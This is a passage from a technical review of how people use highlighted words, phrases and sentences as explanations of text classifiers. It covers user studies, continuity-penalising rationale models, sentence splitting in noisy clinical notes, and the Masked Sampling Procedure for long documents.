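The published rates for film reviews also show how sensitive the measure is. The rate was 0.005 with highlighted words and 0.009 with either highlighted sentences or no highlights, although the sentence group was less accurate than the group with no highlights and took the same average time. The two rates probably match because the researchers averaged the rates of individual workers, so a few fast workers could raise a whole group's result.

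Much of the gain on Wikipedia articles depends on how long workers took, which varied widely. The reported spread around the average time is 1,645 seconds for the word group and 1,146 for the sentence group. If these are standard deviations across 12 and 15 workers, an ordinary t-test on the difference in time gives a p-value of about 0.07. Zafar and colleagues report no significance test for the times or the transfer rates. No later study appears to have repeated their experiment, either with newer classifiers or with more people.

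### Preferring one set of sentences to another

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, also showed people highlighted sentences, but to compare two versions of Zhang and colleagues' 2016 network. One version learns its sentence weights from marked sentences, and the other learns them from the reviews' labels alone.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review along with its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences with the highest weights in one of the networks. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or called them equal. At least two reliable workers had to agree on each answer.

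Over 166 reviews, the workers preferred the network trained on marked sentences in 43.47% of cases and the other network in 20.48%, and judged the two equal in 36.14%. The other network had often picked sentences about the plot, which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion. The workers still preferred its sentences to three random ones in 57% of reviews, but rated the random ones as equal or better in the other 43%.

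This experiment shows that the choice of highlighted sentences matters to readers. It can't show whether highlighting sentences is better than highlighting words, because both copies had whole sentences highlighted. It also measured only support for a classification that the workers already knew, on reviews that both networks had classified correctly.

Strout and colleagues looked briefly at reviews that both networks misclassified. The network trained on marked sentences tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. The cases were too few to support a conclusion, but they suggest that the explanations people prefer could also be more likely to hide errors.

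*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) comes closest to measuring directly which unit of text people prefer in explanations, although it explains generated text rather than classifications. In its study, 43.8% of participants preferred scores for sentences and 56.2% preferred scores at several levels of detail, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why people disliked highlighted words in fake reviews

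In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted words with written reasons as explanations of why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. An existing classifier supplied the word highlights, using Layerwise Relevance Propagation, and ChatGPT wrote the reasons.

To prepare the written version, the researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees mentioned signs such as excessive detail, contradictions, pushy recommendations and a lack of criticism. The researchers listed these signs in a prompt and told ChatGPT to classify the review and explain its answer in the same terms. They then used another prompt to turn the result into a short explanation for shoppers.

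The evaluation had 166 participants. Each of them saw six reviews with both explanations side by side and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). The written reasons won on all six qualities:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
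| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Ratings for satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, and those for trust and help with the decision had a correlation of 0.96. The six favorable results are therefore not independent, and most of the scales probably measured one general preference.

In their comments, most participants said that highlighting marked words without showing why they mattered. Some called it confusing or arbitrary, and one wrote, "I found the word highlighting quite difficult to follow". A few liked it because it was quick. Participants suggested highlighting fewer words, adding notes on why each one mattered, or combining selective highlights with written reasons.

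Word highlights were poorly suited to the task because fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary, so single words reveal little. In one example, the reviewer says the product was a Christmas present for a daughter and later that it was a birthday present for a son. The written explanation described this contradiction, which no single word can show. Highlighting both sentences might have shown it, but the experiment had no sentence highlights. In the published example, the highlighted version also shows the review in lower case without punctuation, which makes it harder to read regardless of the highlights.

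Naveed and colleagues measured only opinions and did not test whether either explanation was faithful. The system had classified all six reviews correctly. Their prompt asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so high trust ratings show that ChatGPT followed the instruction, not that people were right to trust it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, mostly the incorrect ones, and did not meaningfully change the accuracy of their decisions.

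### Highlights beside wrong answers

*HoT* (2025) tested whether highlights help people catch a language model's mistakes. In the study, 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw key facts highlighted in both the question and the answer, and the other saw no highlights.

| Group | Time per answer | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
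|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47 s | 84.48% | 54.83% |
| No highlights | 62 s | 78.82% | 72.21% |

The highlights cut judging time by about a quarter but made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The researchers expect a net benefit in practice because models are usually right. With highlights, people's accuracy rose 5.7 points when the model's answer was correct and fell 17.4 points when it was wrong. These figures imply that highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and even then people miss more of its errors.

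Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found no such effect from highlights. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether short messages from tutors praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label for each message, and in some conditions also highlights, written reasons or both. The researchers arranged for 4 of the 20 labels in each condition to be wrong. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on those four messages, and the average time over all messages.

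| What people saw | Wrong answers, tutors | Wrong answers, others | Time, tutors | Time, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 52% | 54% | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Label | 66% | 76% | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% | 11.1 s | 12.6 s |
| Label and reasons | 75% | 80% | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72% | 84% | 11.9 s | 12.1 s |

The wrong label alone caused most of the drop in accuracy. Adding highlights did not significantly worsen the drop, but adding written reasons did. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. Highlights also nearly doubled the time people took, whereas in *HoT* they reduced it. The messages were short, so highlights could not save much reading.

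The quality of the highlights matters too. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers. Good highlights made workers significantly faster in two of three tasks but not more accurate, and bad highlights could lower their accuracy. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), people had to find the article that matched a summary. On hard questions, highlights from SHAP and from the summarisation model BERTSum lowered accuracy compared with a control group, while highlights from two other methods raised it. The SHAP result is a reason not to assume that scores from a standard explanation method will help a reader, though it isn't evidence against highlighting in general.

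Showing people the evidence without the model's judgment may reduce over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts, using cases where the model's confidence was relatively low. Showing evidence alongside search results, without the model's judgment, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when that judgment was correct. When the judgment was wrong, the evidence did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. The kinds of help that caused over-reliance did not improve accuracy overall.

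### Different units with an unreliable classifier

None of those experiments compared sentences with words. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, did vary the highlighted unit, but only on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their 480 participants predicted how many other people would find a comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges from "small minority" to "large majority".

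The researchers deliberately chose many comments that their model got wrong. They argue that an explanation is useful only if it helps people overturn the model's mistakes more often than it leads them to reject its correct answers. If the model is much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy simply by persuading them to agree. That was impossible in this experiment, because the model was right on only 37.5% of the comments, while people without help were right on 54.4%.

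The model was of the select-then-predict type, so the highlights showed the text from which it had made its prediction. There were three versions:

- The full version highlighted every passage that the model had selected as toxic.
- The partial version highlighted only the one passage that best supported the prediction.
- The keyword version highlighted single toxic words, which came from a separate and much simpler classifier.

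| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 s |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 s |
| Prediction, full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 s |
| Prediction, partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 s |
| Prediction, keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 s |

Seeing the model's prediction drew people towards its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and no version of the highlights significantly changed that. People needed extra time to consider the prediction, but the full highlights removed this delay. Carton and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions. This is weak evidence that the unit of highlighting doesn't matter, because the model classified about half of the comments as non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them, so the three versions often looked alike.

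Highlights changed which mistakes people made. When people saw full highlights without a prediction, they wrongly called fewer comments toxic (13.3%, down from 17.9%) but missed more of the toxic ones (35.3%, up from 27.6%). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked the rest. This could be a greater danger with long documents, since a reader short of time may read only the highlights.

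Their argument about persuasion also applies to Zafar and colleagues' result for Wikipedia articles, where BERT was right 94% of the time and people without highlights were right 62% of the time. Because that gap is so large, any highlight that makes the classifier's answer easier to guess should raise readers' accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the article itself. A fairer test would compare sentence highlights with word highlights on long documents that the classifier gets wrong, but nobody appears to have published one.

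## Does the benefit come from unbroken text or from showing more of it?

Readers in Zafar and colleagues' experiment did slightly better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, although both kinds of highlight covered 10% of the text. An equal limit of this kind controls only the total number of highlighted words. Three other things still change when sentences replace words:

- Continuity. The words of a sentence follow one another, so people can read the highlight as ordinary text.
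- The number of separate pieces. A limit of 40 words allows 40 single words but only two 20-word sentences.
- The context in each piece. The sentence around "gripping" shows that the word isn't praise for the film.

Any of the three could explain an advantage for sentences, and each suggests a different design. If the advantage comes from context, showing a few words on either side of each important word might work as well as showing the whole sentence. If it comes from having fewer separate pieces to read, highlighting fewer words might be enough.

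If the total number of highlighted words is fixed, making a highlight more continuous always means dividing it into fewer pieces. Forty highlighted words in *p* separate pieces always contain 40 − *p* pairs of highlighted neighbours, which gives 38 pairs for two sentences, 32 for eight five-word phrases and none for 40 isolated words.

### Training a model to choose neighbouring words

Some select-then-predict models learn to prefer unbroken text. One is LimitedInk, which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, introduced. Like Lei's model, it marks each token 1 or 0. Its training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on this list of values, *m*:

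Ω(m) = λ₁ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ ‖vecsort(m) − m̂‖

The first term enforces continuity by comparing each token's value with the previous one and adding 1 at every border between kept and dropped text. The list 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 has two borders and 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has six, although both keep three tokens. A piece in the middle of a text has two borders, so the term in effect counts pieces.

The second term controls length. It sorts the values in ascending order and measures how far they are from *m̂*, a list of zeros followed by a one for each token the user wants. The two λ values set each term's weight.

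On film reviews, LimitedInk reached an F1 of 0.90 using half of the text, compared with 0.91 for a classifier given all of it. Without the continuity term, its F1 fell to 0.81.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, reward neighbours instead of penalising borders. Their model gives every word a score *sᵢ* and every pair of adjacent words a bonus *rᵢ* that is never negative. It then looks for the selection *z* with the highest total, using no more than a set number of words:

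score(z) = Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁

The bonus counts only if the model selects both words in an adjacent pair. Suppose a review contains the phrase "slow and dull", whose words score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and much later the word "lifeless", which scores 0.4. With a limit of three words and no bonuses, the best choice is "slow", "dull" and "lifeless", for a total of 1.5. With a bonus of 0.2 per pair, the full phrase is the best choice, with a total of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. With a bonus of 0.1, the phrase totals 1.4, so the scattered words are again the best choice. SPECTRA therefore encourages continuity but still allows an isolated word if its score is high enough.

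If every pair earns the same bonus and the highlight uses the whole limit, the bonus works just like LimitedInk's first term. The number of pairs is the number of words minus the number of pieces, so a bonus for each pair amounts to a penalty for each piece.

SPECTRA selects words by going through the text one word at a time and tracking how much of the limit it has used. Because it doesn't sample at random, its results varied less between training runs than those of most earlier models. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.90 from 20% of the text. A strict rule did more harm, as the F1 of a version of Lei's model fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when Guerreiro and Martins made it choose one unbroken stretch instead of the highest-scoring words.

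On beer reviews, SPECTRA also agreed better with human markings than Lei's model did, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.35 for a single stretch and 0.19 for separate words. Annotators had marked whole sentences in these reviews, which favours any method that prefers unbroken text. Guerreiro and Martins did not test SPECTRA's highlights on readers. They wanted continuity because it seems to improve readability, citing an experiment by Jain and colleagues.

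### One unbroken stretch or many scattered words

Jain and colleagues ran that experiment to evaluate FRESH. They took 100 film reviews and 100 items from MultiRC, a collection in which the reader decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. From each they made extracts of equal length, about 30% of a review or 20% of a passage, consisting of either one unbroken stretch or separate words. Three crowd workers judged each extract without seeing the rest of the text. The table shows how often the majority answer was right.

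| Source of the extract | Film reviews, unbroken | Film reviews, scattered | MultiRC, unbroken | MultiRC, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Lei's model | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| FRESH | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With passages that people had marked as evidence, the workers scored 0.99 on film reviews and 0.87 on MultiRC.

The random extracts give the clearest comparison, because no model chose the words. On film reviews, an unbroken stretch beat scattered words by 19 points, which is more than chance would explain with 100 reviews. Workers also rated the unbroken stretch easier to read, at 3.80 out of 5 compared with 2.07 for scattered words.

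But all three factors changed at once. The film reviews averaged about 800 tokens, so an extract had about 240. If the scattered tokens were picked independently, they would form about 168 pieces averaging 1.4 tokens each. The alternative was a single piece of 240 tokens, or about a dozen sentences. The result shows that people understand a continuous passage better than scattered fragments of a word or two, but not whether two sentences are better than eight phrases.

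Continuity mattered less when the text was well selected. On film reviews, the gap shrank from 19 points with random text to 5 with FRESH and 4 with Lei's model. With only 100 reviews, neither of the smaller gaps is clearly different from zero.

On MultiRC, Lei's model did nine points worse with unbroken text. Workers rated those extracts easier to read than the scattered ones (3.63 against 2.19) and were more confident in their answers (2.90 against 2.45 out of 4), yet they were right only 57% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right just as often on the full test set. The gap could be due to chance, and FRESH showed no such reversal. Another plausible explanation is that MultiRC's questions often draw on several sentences, and a single stretch of about 60 words can miss one of them. Text that reads well can also make people more confident than the evidence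 in it justifies.

### How much text do readers need?

To vary the amount of text shown, Shen and colleagues took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly and made five highlights of each, covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words. They replaced everything else with ellipses of random length so people couldn't tell how long the review was. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Of 200 qualified workers, 110 took part. No worker saw the same review twice, since someone who saw several versions could have pieced the text together.

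For comparison, other workers saw random text from the same reviews, with as many words as LimitedInk's highlights and as many separate pieces as those highlights had on average. This is a better control than randomly scattered words because it keeps continuity roughly equal and changes only which text people see.

When the highlights covered 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's highlights and 63% with random text. The table gives people's F1 scores for the longer highlights.

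| Text shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative reviews, random | Positive reviews, LimitedInk | Positive reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Showing more text helps, especially when LimitedInk selects the text rather than when it is chosen at random. As the share of text shown rose from 20% to 50%, F1 rose by 11 points for both kinds of review with LimitedInk's highlights, and by 6 and 8 points with random extracts. The gains from LimitedInk's highlights flattened at about 40%, well above the 10% to 30% that most earlier work on the same reviews had used.

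Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between highlights and random text at 10% (p = 0.02), but their test compares the average answer, with "positive" counted as 1 and "negative" as 2, rather than how often people were right. Each condition had about 585 answers, so a two-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The shortest highlights were no better than random text, but there is no good evidence that they were worse.

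This study can't isolate the effect of continuity either, because LimitedInk's penalty applied at every highlight length. As the highlights grew, people saw more words, more context, and probably longer pieces.

Both experiments showed people a random 30% of each review, drawn from the same collection, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of breaking text up. Jain and colleagues scored the majority answer of three workers. If workers make mistakes independently, a majority score of 0.84 corresponds to about 0.75 for one worker, and 0.65 to about 0.60. Shen and colleagues' random text was in more than one piece but less broken up than scattered words, and it gave an F1 of 0.66 for negative reviews and 0.75 for positive ones. Accuracy seems to fall as the same amount of text is cut into more pieces, but the workers and instructions differed, so this is only suggestive.

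Both experiments also hid the rest of the text. A reader who sees "gripping" highlighted in a complete review can already read the words around it, so highlighting the whole sentence only shows them where to look. For such a reader, these experiments probably exaggerate the value of context. They may be more accurate for very long documents, because people who skim may see little besides the highlights. Zafar and colleagues' workers probably skimmed the Wikipedia articles.

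### When ten words are enough

Some experiments with isolated words produced much better results than LimitedInk's shortest highlights. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced a method that selects the ten words most informative about a classifier's output. Crowd workers who saw only these words gave the same label as the classifier for 84.4% of 500 film reviews. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students judged 50 film reviews from ten words each and were right 90.1% of the time. That figure excludes reviews a student found neutral or couldn't decide on, and the classifier had labelled all 50 correctly.

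Ten isolated words can be enough to judge a film review, so neither continuity nor much context is necessary for that task. Words like "dull" and "superb" give the verdict by themselves. Isolated words are unlikely to be enough when the evidence lies in how words relate to each other, as in MultiRC. These studies usually use film reviews, which may make word highlights look better than they would on a contract or a medical report.

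### Separate ideas may cost more than extra words

Longer highlights take longer to read, but the number of separate ideas in them may matter more than the number of words. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on written rules in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food or reactions to medicine, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used a short list of rules to answer questions such as whether an alien would like a certain meal. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long.

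Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra item in a rule's outcome added about two seconds, and each new concept (a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly) added about six. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own line and name than when its conditions were written out inside the rules. They were faster with fewer, longer lines than with more, simpler ones, which surprised the researchers. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

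If highlights work the same way, 40 separate words should take more effort than two sentences of the same total length. But this is an analogy, and Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. In their test of new concepts, people had to use every one to reach the answer, whereas someone reading a highlighted review can stop after the first few words if the verdict is obvious.

### Readers misjudge coloured words

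Many tools shade words in proportion to their scores instead of marking only the top ones. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read such shading correctly. Fifty crowd workers saw 150 short sentences from reviews, shaded at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

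The shade had the strongest influence on the answers, as it should, but it wasn't the only one:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important, so people were partly reporting their own opinion of what should matter.
- Ratings rose as the experiment went on.

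In a second study with 25 German speakers, a word's position in the sentence also affected its rating, but position had no significant effect in either English study. Word length affected ratings in all three studies, including one with 60 people that used real Integrated Gradients scores. Bar charts above the words removed the effect of length because every word's bar had the same width.

These studies measured how important a word seemed, not whether the shading helped anyone judge a text. The English sentences had at most about 11 tokens, and nobody rated a whole sentence or passage. Schuff and colleagues therefore did not test whether area matters in the same way for sentences. If it does, a long highlighted sentence will look more important than a short one with the same score. Adding up word scores already favours long sentences, so the two effects would reinforce each other.

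A follow-up study by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, is more directly about continuity. They asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. The shade of a neighbouring word changed the rating, and the direction depended on whether the two words belonged together. When the shading was random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a dark but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. Neighbours also affected ratings when the shading showed SHAP scores, but in a different pattern.

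People therefore don't read a shaded word by itself, even when the score applies to that word alone. This supports scoring "New York" as one unit, but not scoring a 20-word sentence that way, because Jacovi and colleagues studied only pairs of adjacent words.

### An experiment that would separate the three

To find out which factor helps, researchers could show different groups the same long documents with highlights that differ in one respect at a time. For the 400-word film review, six versions would be enough:

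| Version | Highlight | Words | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight key words | 8 | 8 |
| B | The same eight words, each with two words on either side | 40 | 8 |
| C | Separate words from all over the review | 40 | 40 |
| D | Separate words from two 80-word passages | 40 | 40 |
| E | One 20-word stretch from each of those passages, starting mid-sentence | 40 | 2 |
| F | Two complete sentences from those passages | 40 | 2 |

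Comparing A with B shows what nearby context adds when the number of pieces stays the same. C and D are equally broken up, but in D the reader has only two places to look. Those two places are the same in E, but the text is broken up in D and unbroken in E. E and F differ only in whether the highlighted text is a complete sentence.

Each version would also need a counterpart with randomly chosen text, like Shen and colleagues' control, to show how much depends on the choice of text. Half of the readers should see the highlights in the complete document, and the other half should see only the highlights. If sentences help only when the rest is hidden, their advantage comes from showing more text. If they still help when the whole document is visible, the advantage must come from making the important text easier to find or read.

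Such an experiment would be expensive. Detecting a difference like the one between 61% and 65% in Zafar and colleagues' Wikipedia results would take about 2,300 independent judgments per group. Testing six versions with two displays each would take more than 27,000 judgments, not counting the random controls.

Nobody appears to have run it. Naveed and colleagues compared written reasons with word highlights in 2026, but the two differed in far more than these three respects, and the researchers say it was not an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

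The closest precedent, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), compared single words with phrases of two to four words. It used two explanation methods that could produce either, with random words and random phrases as controls. In one task, people saw the highlights within the full text and chose the better of two classifiers. In the other two, they saw only the highlighted fragments and guessed the category. Explanations contained the same number of top-scoring fragments whether these were words or phrases, so phrases showed people more words, as in the comparison of A with B. The texts were product reviews and scientific abstracts, and no version highlighted whole sentences.

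## What counts as good evidence in noisy text?

Most experiments on highlighting have used reviews and encyclopedia articles, where words are usually spelled correctly and sentences end in full stops. Hospital notes and phone transcripts are often much messier. Misspellings and abbreviations make single words hard to interpret, and missing punctuation can leave no clear sentence boundaries.

### What noise does to word highlights

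Tokenizers often split misspellings and abbreviations into fragments because these strings are rare. "Swollen" might be one token, while "swolen" might become "sw", "ole" and "n". A reader learns nothing from a highlight on "ole". Merging the pieces back into words fixes the display, but many abbreviations still make no sense without the words around them. In a hospital note, "sob" means shortness of breath, and "s/p" before "cabg" means that the patient has already had bypass surgery.

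Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, looked at which tokens LIME highlights in noisy text. They used 467 hospital discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones, and a classifier that predicted whether each patient had stayed longer than the median. They collected LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered these out, the list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

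The filtered list looks more medical but may describe the classifier less accurately. In a deletion test on 20 summaries, removing LIME's top one or two tokens usually made the classifier's confidence drop sharply, while removing random tokens had a weaker effect. Miok and colleagues don't report which tokens caused the drops. If some were underscores, the unfiltered highlights were poor medical evidence but an accurate account of the model, like "Posting" in the newsgroup example. Filtering also removes "no", the only difference between "no pain" and "pain".

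The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl (2024) tested four language models on classifying sentiment, detecting signs of forced labour and checking claims. Attribution methods again tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens.

Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and made 500 copies with random words masked, as LIME does. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that contained "presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-." They see this as a basic flaw in LIME, because it calculates its scores from text that no doctor would write. However, they don't give the probability for the intact note. If it was also high, many of the 86 copies may have scored high only because the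 masked words didn't matter.

### Where does a sentence end?

A sentence can supply the context needed to interpret an abbreviation, but only if software can find where the sentence starts and ends. Common sentence splitters often fail where no punctuation separates two sentences, according to *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025). They can also split a sentence at a full stop that doesn't end it. *Natural Language Processing Accurately Categorizes Indications, Findings and Pathology Reports* (2021) gives examples of such full stops from colonoscopy reports, including "Dr. Patil", "size of 3.5 cm" and "No. of polyps:".

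Take an invented note of 30 words that a classifier has labelled "heart failure":

> Seen by Dr. Shah 0910 pt c/o sob worse lying flat wt up 3.5 kg RN any chest pain PT no but ankles swolen and ran out of water tablets

The patient complains of shortness of breath that gets worse lying down, and has gained weight. "RN" and "PT" mark the words of the nurse and the patient. Three simple ways to divide the note give very different units:

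| Where the text is divided | Resulting units |
|---|---|
| After a full stop followed by a capital letter | "Seen by Dr." / the other 27 words |
| After every ten words | "Seen by Dr. Shah 0910 pt c/o sob worse lying" / "flat wt up 3.5 kg RN any chest pain PT" / "no but ankles swolen and ran out of water tablets" |
| At each speaker label | "Seen by Dr. Shah […] wt up 3.5 kg" / "RN any chest pain" / "PT no but ankles swolen […] water tablets" |

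The sentence rule splits the note into one useless unit and another that covers nearly all of it. A better splitter would recognise "Dr." as a title, but it would return all 30 words as a single sentence, so highlighting that sentence would not narrow down the evidence.

Ten-word blocks are always short enough to be useful, but their boundaries are arbitrary. One boundary separates "worse lying" from "flat". Another is more dangerous because it separates the question about chest pain, in the second block, from its answer, "no", in the third. A reader who sees only the second block would think that the patient might have chest pain.

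Dividing the note at speaker labels keeps the patient's reply whole but separates "no" from the question. It doesn't help with the first 15 words, which have no speaker, and it depends on the labels being right. Even if software can find the turns, they may not be a good unit for explaining conversations.

Developers can also train a splitter for one kind of document. *Exploring Optimal Granularity for Extractive Summarization of Unstructured Health Records* (2022) describes Japanese hospital records with missing punctuation, line breaks in the middle of sentences, and spaces where full stops should be. It proposes "clinical segments" as a smaller unit than the sentence. Machine learning was best at locating these segments, while an existing set of 332 rules for finding clauses reached an F1 of only 0.411.

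Explanations can also use larger units, such as whole "medications" or "discharge instructions" sections. *CNSight* (Surana, Law and colleagues, 2025) tested tools for finding sections in 1,000 hospital notes. On continuous text, the rule-based tool MedSpaCy reached an F1 of 88.3. The language model GPT-5-mini reached 63.9 and found only about half of the boundaries. Smaller language models often missed boundaries in medication lists and laboratory results because of abbreviations and dense formatting. Irregular spacing also led both these models and the rule-based tools to insert false breaks. Newer language models may do better, but an explanation that relies on sections inherits the splitter's mistakes.

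### The Masked Sampling Procedure

In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) scored blocks of fixed length, so they didn't have to find sentences. According to *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), Mullenbach and colleagues had similarly asked a clinician in 2018 to rate 14-word extracts as evidence for diagnosis codes. Fixed blocks also suited the data, because Stremmel and colleagues removed most punctuation before training their classifier.

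That classifier was a version of Big Bird, a language model that saves memory by linking each token to only some of the others. It could read up to 32,768 tokens at once and predicted which of 50 common diagnoses and procedures applied to a hospital stay. The Masked Sampling Procedure explains its predictions as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full document and record the probability of each diagnosis.
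2. Divide the document into blocks of ten tokens.
3. Make a copy in which each block has a 10% chance of being replaced by mask tokens, independently of the others.
4. Run the classifier on the copy and record how far each probability has fallen.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Score each block by comparing the copies that lack it with the copies that contain it.

For a block *b* and a given diagnosis, the score is:

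importance(*b*) = average fall with *b* masked − average fall with *b* present

Suppose the classifier gives "atrial fibrillation" a probability of 0.80 for the full document. Copies without a given block average 0.50, a fall of 0.30. Copies with the block average 0.72, a fall of 0.08, because they are missing other blocks. Subtracting the second fall from the first removes the typical effect of the other missing blocks, so the block's importance is 0.30 − 0.08, or 0.22.

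The classifier nearly always sees about 90% of the document, so this score isn't a Shapley value, which would average over selections of every size. Masking so little keeps the copies closer to ordinary text. But the procedure rarely masks every mention of a diagnosis at once, so repeated evidence may get low scores, as with Ob-HEx.

### Could the score be due to chance?

Two blocks with no effect will still get slightly different scores, because different blocks happen to be missing alongside them. Stremmel and colleagues therefore calculate a p-value for each block with a bootstrap test, which estimates random variation by repeatedly resampling the results. The null hypothesis is that the block matters no more than randomly chosen ones.

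The test collects the falls in probability from all copies without the block. It then draws many random samples from these falls, with replacement, and averages each sample. If nearly all of these averages are larger than the average fall across all copies, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the p-value should be small. The published pseudocode counts the averages that are larger, which would give important blocks a p-value near 1. This is presumably a mistake, since the published examples of important blocks all have p-values below 0.001.

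A small p-value shows that masking the block changes the output, but not that the change is large or that the block is medically relevant. Long documents also produce many false alarms. The median discharge summary in the study had 1,430 tokens, or 143 blocks. If none of them mattered, about seven would still have a p-value below 0.05 for any one diagnosis.

### Why longer documents don't need more runs

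With *N* copies and a masking probability of *P*, each block is missing from about *N* × *P* copies. To mask every block about *J* times, the procedure needs:

*N* = *J* ÷ *P*

With *J* = 100 and *P* = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 runs. This number doesn't depend on the document's length because each run tests many blocks together. Each copy of a 1,430-token summary is missing about 14 blocks, while each copy of a 32,768-token record is missing about 328.

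Stremmel and colleagues compared their procedure with Sampling and Occlusion (Jin and colleagues, 2020), which masks one block at a time. It also uses a language model to replace the surrounding words with plausible alternatives and averages over many replacements, so that the score depends less on the exact wording nearby. With 100 replacements per block, a document of 143 blocks requires about 14,300 runs, and one twice as long requires twice as many.

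The table gives the average time to explain one discharge summary, based on 20 summaries.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | 17.81 hours |
| Masked Sampling Procedure, *P* = 0.1 | 0.89 hours |
| Masked Sampling Procedure, *P* = 0.5 | 0.18 hours |

Stremmel and colleagues advertise a speed-up of up to 100 times, which applies to *P* = 0.5. At *P* = 0.1, the setting the clinicians evaluated, the procedure was 20 times faster but still took 53 minutes per summary.

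Total time also grows with length because the classifier takes longer to read a longer text, even though the number of runs stays the same. In a separate test at *P* = 0.1, the average time rose from 0.33 minutes for 500 tokens to 6.31 minutes for 1,000. A longer document may also need more runs to produce equally reliable scores, because it has more blocks that could reach the top of the ranking by chance.

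The saving is greatest for pairs of blocks, which need *J* ÷ *P*² runs, or 10,000 at these settings. Stremmel and colleagues looked for pairs whose joint importance exceeded the sum of their separate scores. The blocks in these pairs were a median of 490 tokens apart, which they take as a sign that Big Bird combines distant information. But two random places in a summary of 1,430 to 1,930 tokens are typically about 420 to 565 tokens apart, so the distance alone is weak evidence.

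### A blind test with two clinicians

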